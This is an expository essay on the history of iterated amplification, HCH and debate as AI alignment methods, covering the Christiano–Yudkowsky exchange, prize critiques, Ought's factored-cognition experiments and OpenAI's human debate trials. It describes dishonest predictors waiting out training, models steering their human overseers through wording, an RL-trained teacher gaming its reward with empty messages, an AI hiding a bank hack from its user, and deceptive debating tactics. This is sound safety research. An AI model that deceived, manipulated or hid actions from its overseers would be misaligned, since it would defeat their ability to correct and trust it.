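Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built an imitator around this kind of check. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks the person. For example, if one model gives options A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator picks A 50% of the time, picks B 30% of the time, and asks 20% of the time. They proved that when the imitator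 takes over, the probability of events that would be unlikely with the person in charge stays within a bound, and that the imitator asks less and less often.

They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. In Yudkowsky's example, an imitator that took both predictors seriously would ask for help with about one message in a million and would never send the bad one. It would still need millions of honest answers to discredit the dishonest predictor, but it could operate safely in the meantime. However, the proof assumes that one of the candidate models is correct, and the simulation tested only candidates that were mistaken about the clients' tastes, not deceptive ones.

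### The cost of a million predictors

Running a million predictors instead of one takes about a million times as much computation. Yudkowsky thought a project slowed that much would lose to its rivals, and wanted a slowdown closer to twentyfold. Christiano conceded the point and set a stricter limit, writing that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he cared more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about keeping aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI, while MIRI was more willing to settle for a system with very narrow abilities.

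Christiano had offered the million predictors to show how someone might solve the problem at all, and did not consider them a necessary part of amplification. He had also considered versions that needed less computation, such as a single model that represents a large ensemble implicitly. By the time he replied to Yudkowsky, he had grown pessimistic about these, partly because he suspected that even a million predictors would be too few. He had mostly abandoned the proposal that the objection defeated, and had placed his hopes in verification and transparency instead.

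### Yudkowsky's conditions and Christiano's verdict

Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in amplification. In one condition he refers to a "pivotal act", his term for an action large enough to end the danger from other AI projects.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Where the exchange left it |
|---|---|
| Developers can build good enough imitators before some other AI ends the world | Christiano did not answer on timing |
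| Imperfect copies, and copies of teams of copies, stay as good as the people they imitate | Christiano conceded that imitation alone could not ensure this, and deferred to oversight and worst-case training |
| The copies together can carry out a pivotal act, and their alignment carries over to the whole | Deferred to experiments on splitting up hard thinking |
| Developers can trust one AI to do the imitating, or can combine many that they don't trust | Christiano conceded that large ensembles would probably fail, and deferred to the same two methods |
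| The method needs few human samples, perhaps from 100 trustworthy people | Christiano claimed that this was solvable but gave no method |
| The slowdown is nearer twenty to one than a million to one | Christiano conceded the requirement and tightened it |

Yudkowsky would have accepted a method that needed millions of samples if someone had also shown how a trustworthy government could run the project, but he did not believe such a government existed. Christiano replied that needing a million people would not rule the method out, and that their disagreement was almost entirely technical. Yudkowsky summarized his view by saying that amplification could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

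Christiano accepted the difficulties, but he had the impression that Yudkowsky considered them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he didn't see why. He mainly compared his approach with a rival one, MIRI's study of the mathematical foundations of reasoning and decision-making. He expected that work to help a little, but thought it put off the main problems, including harmful optimization and X-and-only-X, which would arise there too.

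If Christiano was right, this was a good reason to work on amplification instead of MIRI's program. But both approaches could share a difficulty that neither can overcome, so the comparison is little evidence that amplification would succeed. Christiano did not claim that it would. He thought it was normal for alignment researchers to have ideas that solved some problems and left others clearly marked as open.

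### Imitation after language models

Language models have since made loose imitation common. Developers first train a base model to predict text, much of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning to change its behavior, which raises different concerns from the first stage.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defended the imitation stage by arguing that an AI that took control of the world would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done so. They also argued that a dishonest predictor could not survive training by behaving well until its release. Such a predictor would need one part to work out what a person would do and another to approve that answer until release. The second part does nothing useful during training, so training should remove or repurpose it. If this is correct, Yudkowsky's million predictors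 would contain far fewer dishonest ones than he feared. Cohen and Hutter relied on argument alone and did not extend their case to reinforcement learners, which choose actions for reward.

A common safeguard in the second stage is to limit how far training can move the model from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argued that this can fail even if the base model imitates people well. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives a small probability to simple behaviors that no person would choose, because it can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then select for them.

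They tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model, acting as a teacher that earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A tight limit on how far the teacher could depart from the base model let it fully adopt only behaviors that the base model would show at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Even so, the teacher often sent empty messages. With a looser limit, it settled on sending empty messages, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model preferred the base model's teaching to the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons under the tight limit and 89% under the loose one.

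Silence is a mild fault and easier to see than a hidden transmitter, and the experiment did not test every step of the theory. But it shows that a model that starts by imitating people can learn to do things people would not do when it is trained further. Cohen and colleagues proposed replacing the base model with the cautious imitator that asks for help when its models disagree. They could not test this because nobody knew how to run such an imitator efficiently enough to be practical.

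## The criticism Christiano invited and the changes to HCH

On March 8, 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, gave people until April 20 to post a link to a paper, essay or code, which could be older than the contest. He would pick one to three winners and did not promise that his choices would be defensible. Yudkowsky wrote *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* eight days after the announcement.

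Christiano already knew of many possible problems and wanted an argument that one of them had no solution, ideally by showing that each of the natural fixes fails. He welcomed strange assumptions, because he hoped for a method that would work even under very pessimistic ones. In the comments, he said he was aiming for a method whose extra computation shrinks, as a share of the total, as the AI becomes more complex. An argument that the extra computation would always equal the computation used by the unaligned AI would have qualified for the prize.

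He listed six obstacles that might kill the approach:

- Some important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person, and also impossible to split up safely.
- Amplification may run into the same basic problems that MIRI was studying.
- Repeated rounds may magnify some errors, or some harmful optimization, beyond control.
- Corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification. In Christiano's sense, a corrigible AI tries to help its user and keeps the user in control.
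- It may be impossible to guarantee safe behavior in the worst case.
- Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works.

Christiano gave $5,000 to Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote about AI risk, $3,000 to Eric Langlois, and $2,000 to William Saunders. An entry by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, won nothing, although one reader called it basically the first serious critique of HCH they had seen.

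### Armstrong on what each round must preserve

Amplification is supposed to be safe because a trustworthy A[n] leads to a trustworthy A[n+1]. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong objected that agents are aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the courses of action open to it. Armstrong agreed that some process could probably keep A[n+1] aligned on T[n] using P[n]. But the scheme needs A[n+1] to be aligned on the harder tasks in T[n+1], with the larger set of options in P[n+1].

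Helpers also need context. A helper driving someone to an important meeting can't tell if running over a pigeon is acceptable unless it knows whether the bird is common or the last male of its species. Telling every helper everything would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Armstrong thought writing instructions that cover every such case would be as hard as building a fully aligned AI.

In later rounds, H depends on summaries and predictions from models far more capable than H. Armstrong argued that these models could steer H to any decision through choice of wording, even if every statement was true. A shared bias would be enough, without any conspiracy, and H could introduce one by accident. For example, if H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan H likes, distillation trains A[n+1] to win H's approval quickly. After a few more rounds,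 the models may be very good at manipulating H. Checking models for corruption might only select those that look uncorrupted. Armstrong compared the process to a random walk through possible minds.

Another entrant looked at how errors build up over many rounds. The concern was that a model might answer a question confidently when it was too unlike the training data. If round i has probability pᵢ of causing a safety failure, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through n rounds safely is

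(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With a 1% risk of failure per round, the chance that no round fails is 82% after 20 rounds and 37% after 100. This chance approaches zero as rounds are added, unless the risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Developers can't easily check whether they do, because they don't yet have the questions that later models will face.

Christiano agreed that he needed a guarantee about questions nobody could sample in advance. But he counted only certain mistakes as failures. A model could guess wrong about what its user wanted, as long as it treated the guess as provisional and did nothing irreversible. He was optimistic that models could learn to avoid the dangerous mistakes, but thought this might be "the diciest part of the scheme".

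*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates the success rate of a related process, in which overseers supervise stronger systems in several steps. In its numerical examples, even with the best number of steps, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage expects to score about ten times as many points as the opponent. The estimates concern only differences in ability, so they do not test Armstrong's claim that the models' aims would drift.

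Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility. The models were only supposed to be helpful and keep the user in control, not to learn H's values. A small error in learning values might make an AI resist correction, while an error in learning corrigibility would probably have to be larger to do the same. Dai warned that this advantage could prove illusory. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, answered that a strong form of corrigibility makes no sense without a full understanding of human values, and is redundant once one has that understanding. Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or found a training method that would ensure corrigibility.

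### Security amplification

Christiano had been working on the danger of manipulation before the prize. He defined an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding more people protects a group against random lapses, because few will lapse at once, but not against an attack, because ten copies of the same person will all fall for the same argument. In October 2016, he proposed security amplification, combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

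His method, explained in *universality and security amplification*, ensures that nobody reads a long message. Each message contains a little text and some pointers to other messages, and people can pass on a pointer without reading what it points to. The group can therefore work on a whole book while each person sees only fragments.

To say when this would be safe, Christiano needed a measure of how complex a question is. He imagined a well-meaning person choosing questions at random. If the person has probability µ(Q) of choosing question Q, its complexity is

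k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Suppose the simplest successful attack has complexity kᴬ, and the group can break every question into pieces of complexity k⁰ or less. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, nobody reads a successful attack.

This works only if splitting a question makes it simpler. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it contains little information about the original. Christiano assumed that half of the randomly chosen questions come from splitting another random question. If each question splits into 16 parts, a particular part comes up this way 1/32 as often as its parent question. To be simpler, the part must therefore leave out about five bits of information about the original, since 2⁵ is 32. Christiano was sure that a better definition of complexity existed, and left finding one as an open problem.

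He also estimated how many questions people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so checking the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions seemed practical. He felt fairly safe relying on that many questions containing no attack, but not 10³⁰.

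Saunders calculated how little a person could read under these limits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and about 10³⁰ possible phrases of seven or eight words. Ordinary English is more predictable, so the same range allows about 10 to 38 words of it.

The drawback is that people can't use skills that depend on seeing the whole task, such as translating a sentence. Christiano accepted this and called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily smart, and could make up for the lost skills by learning to use outside sources safely.

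His proposed tests covered people, but the models that imitate them could have weaknesses of their own. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), even AI programs with superhuman ability at a narrow task are highly vulnerable to attack. The paper argues that such weaknesses would defeat many alignment proposals, because most use helper models to align the main one.

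### Dai's dilemma

*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, the post that won Dai the largest award, examined how short messages would affect corrigibility. To help someone, a person works out what they mean, weighs the request against their values, and takes care to leave them in control. People can't fully explain how they do this, and they may need to see the whole request to do it. Messages long enough to carry the whole request can also carry an attack, but if messages are short enough to be safe, H becomes an overly literal helper who may not notice that a sentence has two meanings.

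Christiano proposed learning the missing skills from outside sources. Dai doubted this would work. The early helpers could do little more than follow literal instructions, so it was unclear what they added to ordinary machine learning. Consulting people also brought back the dilemma, since long questions might corrupt the people consulted and short ones would not draw out everything they knew.

Much of the discussion that followed was about what counted as a failure. Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make some money and hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano regarded this as incompetence, but said the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to stop it. He wanted to begin with a simple core of reasoning that was never incorrigible in this way, and expected amplification to make it better at understanding users. Dai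 replied that an AI with a poor understanding of its user would either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano thought other factors could make up for this, and called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection".

Splitting tasks could also make them harder to learn. Dai gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule. A neural network might learn to do this directly from measurements, while a tree of people might first have to learn to simulate quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that learning all the sub-tasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. He suggested the tree could also use patterns that worked for no known reason, if someone could argue they were safe. This would make the approach more competitive but bring back the kind of opaque reasoning that splitting tasks was supposed to avoid.

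### Langlois, Saunders and the person in HCH

Short messages can protect each person in the tree from manipulation while making the tree as a whole easier to attack. Langlois argued that a tree passing short messages is probably Turing complete, meaning it can run any program given suitable input. He compared the danger to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique in which an attacker makes a program misbehave by running pieces of its existing code in a new order. An attacker might similarly make the tree produce any output through a series of steps that each look harmless. Saunders pointed out that people who see only fragments are less likely to notice such an attack.

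Saunders won his award for explaining how much message length matters. The long-message version is easy to understand and seems to need less theory, but Christiano thought the short-message version was more likely to work. Saunders warned that readers might be too optimistic if they combined the appeal of the long-message version with Christiano's confidence in the short-message version.

In 2019, Saunders described three ways to imagine the person in HCH. He named one after Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and argued that this version left out most of the work needed to make HCH safe.

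| Who answers | Reason to trust the answers | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An online worker using common sense | The worker means well and thinks like a human | The system may hand control to an unsafe process as it grows |
| A table of responses to 100 million questions, written by safety researchers | The researchers can study and test the rules | They must find a way to correct every mistake, and nobody uses judgment when a question arrives |
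| A worker following a manual written by safety researchers | The researchers have tested how people apply it | With short messages, the worker can correct typos but not much else |

The restriction is severe because, if H can receive only a fixed set of messages, developers can record H's response to each one in a table and then do without H. People limited to those messages therefore can't do anything together that copies of the table couldn't. A commenter objected that this again left researchers to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance, which learning from people was supposed to make unnecessary. Saunders partly agreed, but thought that a large table could include many extra checks, such as a thousand questions designed to reveal when something had gone wrong. Christiano had estimated about a 50% chance that amplification, if it worked, would use an explicit set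 of reasoning rules instead of a messier one learned from people.

### What the prize added

The prize did not produce an argument that made Christiano give up the approach. Dai had not entered the winning post, and Christiano asked for permission to count it. In the post, Dai developed an obstacle from Christiano's own list and responded to a proposal Christiano had already published.

Ordinary discussion had changed Christiano's plans before. When a commenter asked for examples of persuasive criticism, his examples included an earlier comment by the same person, which had made him lower his goals for security amplification. He also credited discussions with MIRI researchers for much of his pessimism about using a single model in place of a large ensemble.

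The contest did bring out some new points. Langlois gave Christiano a reason to think security amplification would be harder than it looked. Another commenter raised a strategic danger they had not seen anyone mention, that amplification might look safe enough to tempt governments or companies into using it before anyone had solved its less obvious problems. The comments also showed that readers often misunderstood the proposal. One entrant objected that people have no coherent values for an AI to infer from their behavior, and Christiano had to explain that his scheme did not work that way. Dai, who had followed Christiano's work for years, had misunderstood what he meant by corrigibility. After their discussion, Christiano published a clearer definition of alignment, under which an aligned AI can still make mistakes.

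The prize was a weak test of whether amplification could work. Christiano judged objections to his own proposal, and critics had to rule out every reasonable fix to it. He admitted that he had not explained the proposal clearly and that it was still changing. The critics' failure to find a decisive objection was therefore only slight evidence in its favor. Dai also wanted experiments, and sent the post to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, an organization preparing to study how people split up difficult questions. A commenter suggested having a malicious expert recommend deceptive actions, to see whether people reading only fragments would catch them, but there were no plans to run that test.

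## Experiments on splitting hard thinking into small tasks

Experiments could test part of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, namely whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can together solve it when it seems to need sustained understanding. Researchers call this way of working factored cognition. Each part has to be self-contained, so that someone could do one step of a physics problem without knowing that it is about physics.

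An experiment of this kind can support one of three claims:

- **Some tasks:** People or models can split up at least some difficult tasks.
- **All tasks that matter:** They can split up nearly everything a powerful AI would need to do. Amplification needs something close to this, because one part that nobody can split may hold up the whole task.
- **Competitive price:** They can do it without spending much more than someone who tackles the task whole.

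Stuhlmüller was preparing such studies at Ought in 2018, and the organization ran experiments with people until 2020. Christiano donated to Ought and called it one of the most promising projects in AI alignment.

### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming puzzles in relay. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper. Each player worked for ten minutes, with a shared document for notes and a window for code, then handed over to someone new. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers.

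In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans reported that 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four, in about 48 hours of work. They estimated that one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

Few of the problems got a fair trial, so this failure is less clear than it looks. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 problems is 72 minutes each on average, or about seven turns. A single player might have needed at least that long. Ought (2018) also pointed out in a progress report that some players could not have solved the problems alone, so splitting the work was not always to blame. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

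The 41 players in the longest chain made real progress but never found the mistake in one line of their code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same participant got furthest when there was an obvious self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players could therefore work in small pieces once somebody had found good ones, but finding them required understanding the whole problem. Relay players could at least see that problem, unlike most people in an HCH tree.

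### Trees of questions

Ought's other experiments used a web application called Mosaic, which arranged work in a tree and showed each person one question at a time. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. Participants mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

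Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and warned that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. The groups took at least six times as long as one person would on a fairly easy task.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, produced a more theoretical result with a question-answering program that records its user's steps and repeats them when they apply again. Elkins built the program and used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. The program could then evaluate every other expression automatically from the recorded steps. This supports Langlois's point that a tree of questions can run any program, but it does not answer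 Yudkowsky's worry about people running programs they do not understand.

### Checking answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people do tasks in pieces to having them check other people's answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, and checking is often easier than doing. Developers would also rather use a capable model as it is and check its answers than rebuild its abilities out of small steps.

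In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters. Two experts, who could read the whole review, gave competing answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. They could not misquote the review. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and for each question a different judge decided which expert's reply to believe, using the same procedure. This combined the opposing experts of debate with the tree of questions used in amplification.

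The trees of sub-questions still grew too large. Twenty-two people worked on one of them for more than two months, completing 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions, without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as a debate follows one line of argument. It had also expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played, but most strategies suited only this game, and Ought's staff found it hard to think of better ones. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

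*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a simpler experiment. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, along with an argument for the claim. A second expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. Participants each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. If the estimate for any step fell below a set threshold, the whole claim was rejected. Ought analyzed 2,722 of these judgments on 49 arguments.

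| What participants judged | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (only two accepted) | 8% | 55% |
| The claim, with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim given sub-claims, and each sub-claim given quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the data. For the deepest arguments, the best rule in effect followed the most skeptical participant at each step. A rule that used the median estimate and a threshold of 75% was right only 55% of the time, little better than chance, since about half the claims were false. The researchers also could not show that two levels of argument worked better than one, although the case for amplification depends on deeper trees being more capable.

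One false claim that got through was that a film features high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotations in which Ebert calls the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, as a reader of the whole review could tell from details such as one character's college degree. But those details were scattered through the review, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters of text. True claims could also be hard to support with short quotations, because a paragraph can show that the critic likes a film even though no single sentence in it does.

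Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help with such cases, but had not tested either. Its employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and looked for claims that suited two-level trees. The study is therefore modest evidence that people can check some short arguments piece by piece, but it provides little evidence about harder ones.

Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In Ought's *AMA*, an August 2022 question-and-answer session, staff said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often could not tell whether the task was too hard or the method did not work.

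### Wentworth's critique

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the answer had always been obvious. In 2022 he published a critique that he described as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, harsher than his considered view. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen employees would expect it to fail. He wrote that real bureaucrats mostly mean well, but that good coordination and good ways of dividing work are scarce.

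Wentworth had heard from a participant in the relay experiment that people kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. But on one of the four solved problems, three players in a row quickly built on what the others had done.

Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary business. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but he expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two could together. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could also write code. Companies would profit greatly from closing this gap, but after centuries of trying they have no general way to do it. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But an alignment method based on splitting problems would have to split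 nearly all of them, and he thought a single exception could ruin it.

The critique therefore carries weight against the claim about all tasks that matter, but the contract example is better evidence about the price and quality of split work. An owner with a lawyer does worse than one person who knows everything, but presumably much better than the owner alone, and amplification only needs the team to beat its individual members. How much worse the team can acceptably be than a single expert depends on what rival AI developers can achieve without splitting tasks.

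An engineer who replied to Wentworth argued that a team of ten can design a better device than any one member only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and a person who sees only the laser will not think of it. The engineer expected the same project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

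### Replies to Wentworth

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought HCH differed from a human bureaucracy in important ways. Typical employees do not share their organization's aims, while copies of one well-trained model could. Developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and have every copy follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. If each question were split in two for 100 rounds, the tree would have about 2¹⁰⁰ agents and could use strategies that no company can. Wentworth doubted that size would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He accepted the point about procedures, but said that if so much depended on them, researchers should be testing them on people. Ought's difficulty in finding good strategies suggests that such procedures are not easy to design.

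Shah had also predicted the relay results before anyone played. For a hard puzzle that would take one person about five hours, he expected relay to be more than 50 times slower, requiring over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. That is five times as much work as Ought's volunteers did on all 40 problems. He would have been much more optimistic with 30-minute turns. Since people hopeful about amplification expected small groups with short turns to fail, the failure is weak evidence against HCH.

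This defense makes the idea hard to test. One defender agreed that amplification might still work even if no small group of people ever managed to solve a hard textbook exercise in pieces. According to this defender, Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety, not tasks where failure would rule the approach out. That is a reasonable way to do early research, but it meant that the argument for amplification depended on successes, and there were few of them.

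Dai, who had doubts about HCH for other reasons, pointed out that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms to their members' conflicting interests. He found it unclear why the problems of real organizations should remain if everyone shares the same aims and labor is free. Wentworth answered that the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems, even though people largely shared a goal. Another commenter described housemates who trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules during the pandemic. The negotiations ended when they began charging each person a dollar per unit of infection risk, because everyone could then see from the price how much their choices affected the others. People with shared aims still need to exchange information, and limits on time and message length make that difficult.

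### Language models that split tasks

In 2019, Ought also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split problems itself. One system broke complicated factual questions into simpler ones, searched the web for the answers and combined them. Its final answer was right about 30% of the time. Another learned to split estimation problems. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, it should ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide. It chose the same step as a person 15% of the time.

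Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, avoided this difficulty in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) by fixing the split in advance. Their program cut a novel into short passages, and a version of GPT-3, which could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some idea of the story so far. For training, people wrote summaries of single passages or groups of summaries and compared pairs written by the model. They could use the summaries one level down to judge a summary of a whole book without reading the book.

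This applied amplification's basic idea to a task that people care about, and it worked to a degree. The model produced sensible summaries of books hundreds of thousands of words long, and they matched human quality for about 5% of books. Splitting the task also made supervision much cheaper, since each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much if someone had had to read the whole book.

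The summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary begins with his childhood and follows his route into politics, while the model's best one opens with the 2008 election and lists events from his presidency. An earlier version of the model mentioned a woman named Laura who has breast cancer without explaining who she was. A reader who sees one passage at a time can't easily tell which details will matter 300 pages later, and later steps can't recover what an earlier summary left out. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be split up. Their results support the claim that some hard tasks can be, but they chose one with an obvious split.

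Elicit applied the same approach to research papers. To find out whether a study was double-blind, a model can check whether the participants and the researchers knew who received the treatment, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a given paragraph mentions one. Here too, researchers already knew how to divide the question. By August 2022, about 10,000 people were using Elicit each month.

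### Teams of agents in 2025

Newer models can decide for themselves how to divide a task and pass parts of it to other agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on the same tasks, under fixed computing budgets. The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Web navigation:** Teams without a central manager did 9.2% better than a single agent. Such tasks let agents explore many possibilities in parallel.
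- **Financial reasoning:** Teams with a central coordinator improved on a single agent.
- **Planning:** Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each step of a plan had to respect constraints set by the steps before it.

The effort of coordination also hurt performance on tasks that required many software tools, such as business workflows with 16 tools. When a single agent was already more than about 45% accurate on a task, adding agents tended to make the results worse.

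These results confirm that splitting helps with some tasks and show that it can be a poor use of a fixed budget on others. The planning tasks are the closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they require someone to keep the whole problem in mind at once. If a team does worse than its members, training a model to copy the team will make the model worse, which is the opposite of what amplification is meant to do. However, amplification lets the team use far more computation than one agent, at least during training, and the study gave teams no such advantage. The study is therefore stronger evidence about whether amplification uses computation efficiently enough to compete than about what a very large tree could eventually do. The 45% figure also makes the extra computation harder to justify as models improve, since a team adds least on tasks that a single agent already does fairly well.

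## Human debates at OpenAI and the obfuscated arguments problem

Ought's experiments were slow partly because nobody could see the whole tree of questions, so each question needed a different person. A tree of 30 questions requires 30 people, while a debate over the same material requires two debaters and a judge. In an April 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for studying debate. Barnes and Christiano mostly expected developers to end up using something closer to amplification. But they thought the two methods had basically the same limits, so a winning dishonest strategy in debate would point to a problem in amplification too.

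### Physics questions as a test

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang had people play the parts of the AI debaters. *Writeup* explained the idea with the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. If researchers could find rules under which non-experts reliably get good answers out of human experts, they could try the same rules on models.

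Two people who understood a question debated it, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. A judge who did not understand the question had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so a small edge over guessing would not have been enough. The high target also let the team recognize failures without running hundreds of debates for a statistical comparison.

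Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and melting does not change that weight. The team looked for questions that confused attentive judges but had one clear answer and no single decisive argument for it. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

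The team repeatedly ran debates, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules. By August 2020 they wanted outsiders to attack the rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception", and offered $30 an hour to anyone willing to train as an honest debater. Judges now had five minutes and read only the final round. The team recruited them through online marketplaces for small paid tasks, and many of the first recruits were inattentive, so the team added a screening test. A judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

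### How dishonest debaters won, and what the team changed

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one. A dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side asked what that meant and added its own question, to stall and regain control of the conversation. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the best parts of their own arguments.

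The team answered each kind of failure with a new rule.

| How the dishonest side won | Repair |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Structured rounds, in which both sides state claims and objections and the next round is about one of them |
| Making true claims that together give a false impression | An extra question, open to debate like any other, about which answer the claims really support |
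| Exploiting doubt about what counts as "true" | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| Using a phrase in two senses | Cross-examination of a saved copy of the debater |
| Returning to the same point forever | A small payment from the debater's score for choosing what to discuss next |
| Stating probabilities with too much confidence | A scoring rule that punishes overconfidence |
| Relying on claims that cannot all be true together | Each probability takes the debater's earlier answers as given |

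In the 2019 version of the structured rounds, each side supported its position with two to four claims totaling no more than 250 characters. Each side then listed objections to the other's claims, and the other side could concede or contest each objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the whole debate, so the judge had to settle only one narrow point.

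The payments relied on the debaters' knowledge. When two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, the judge can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can. An honest debater who has spotted a real mistake can pay several times to steer the debate toward it, because winning at the end more than makes up for the payments. A dishonest debater who pays to search a sound argument finds no mistake and doesn't recover the money.

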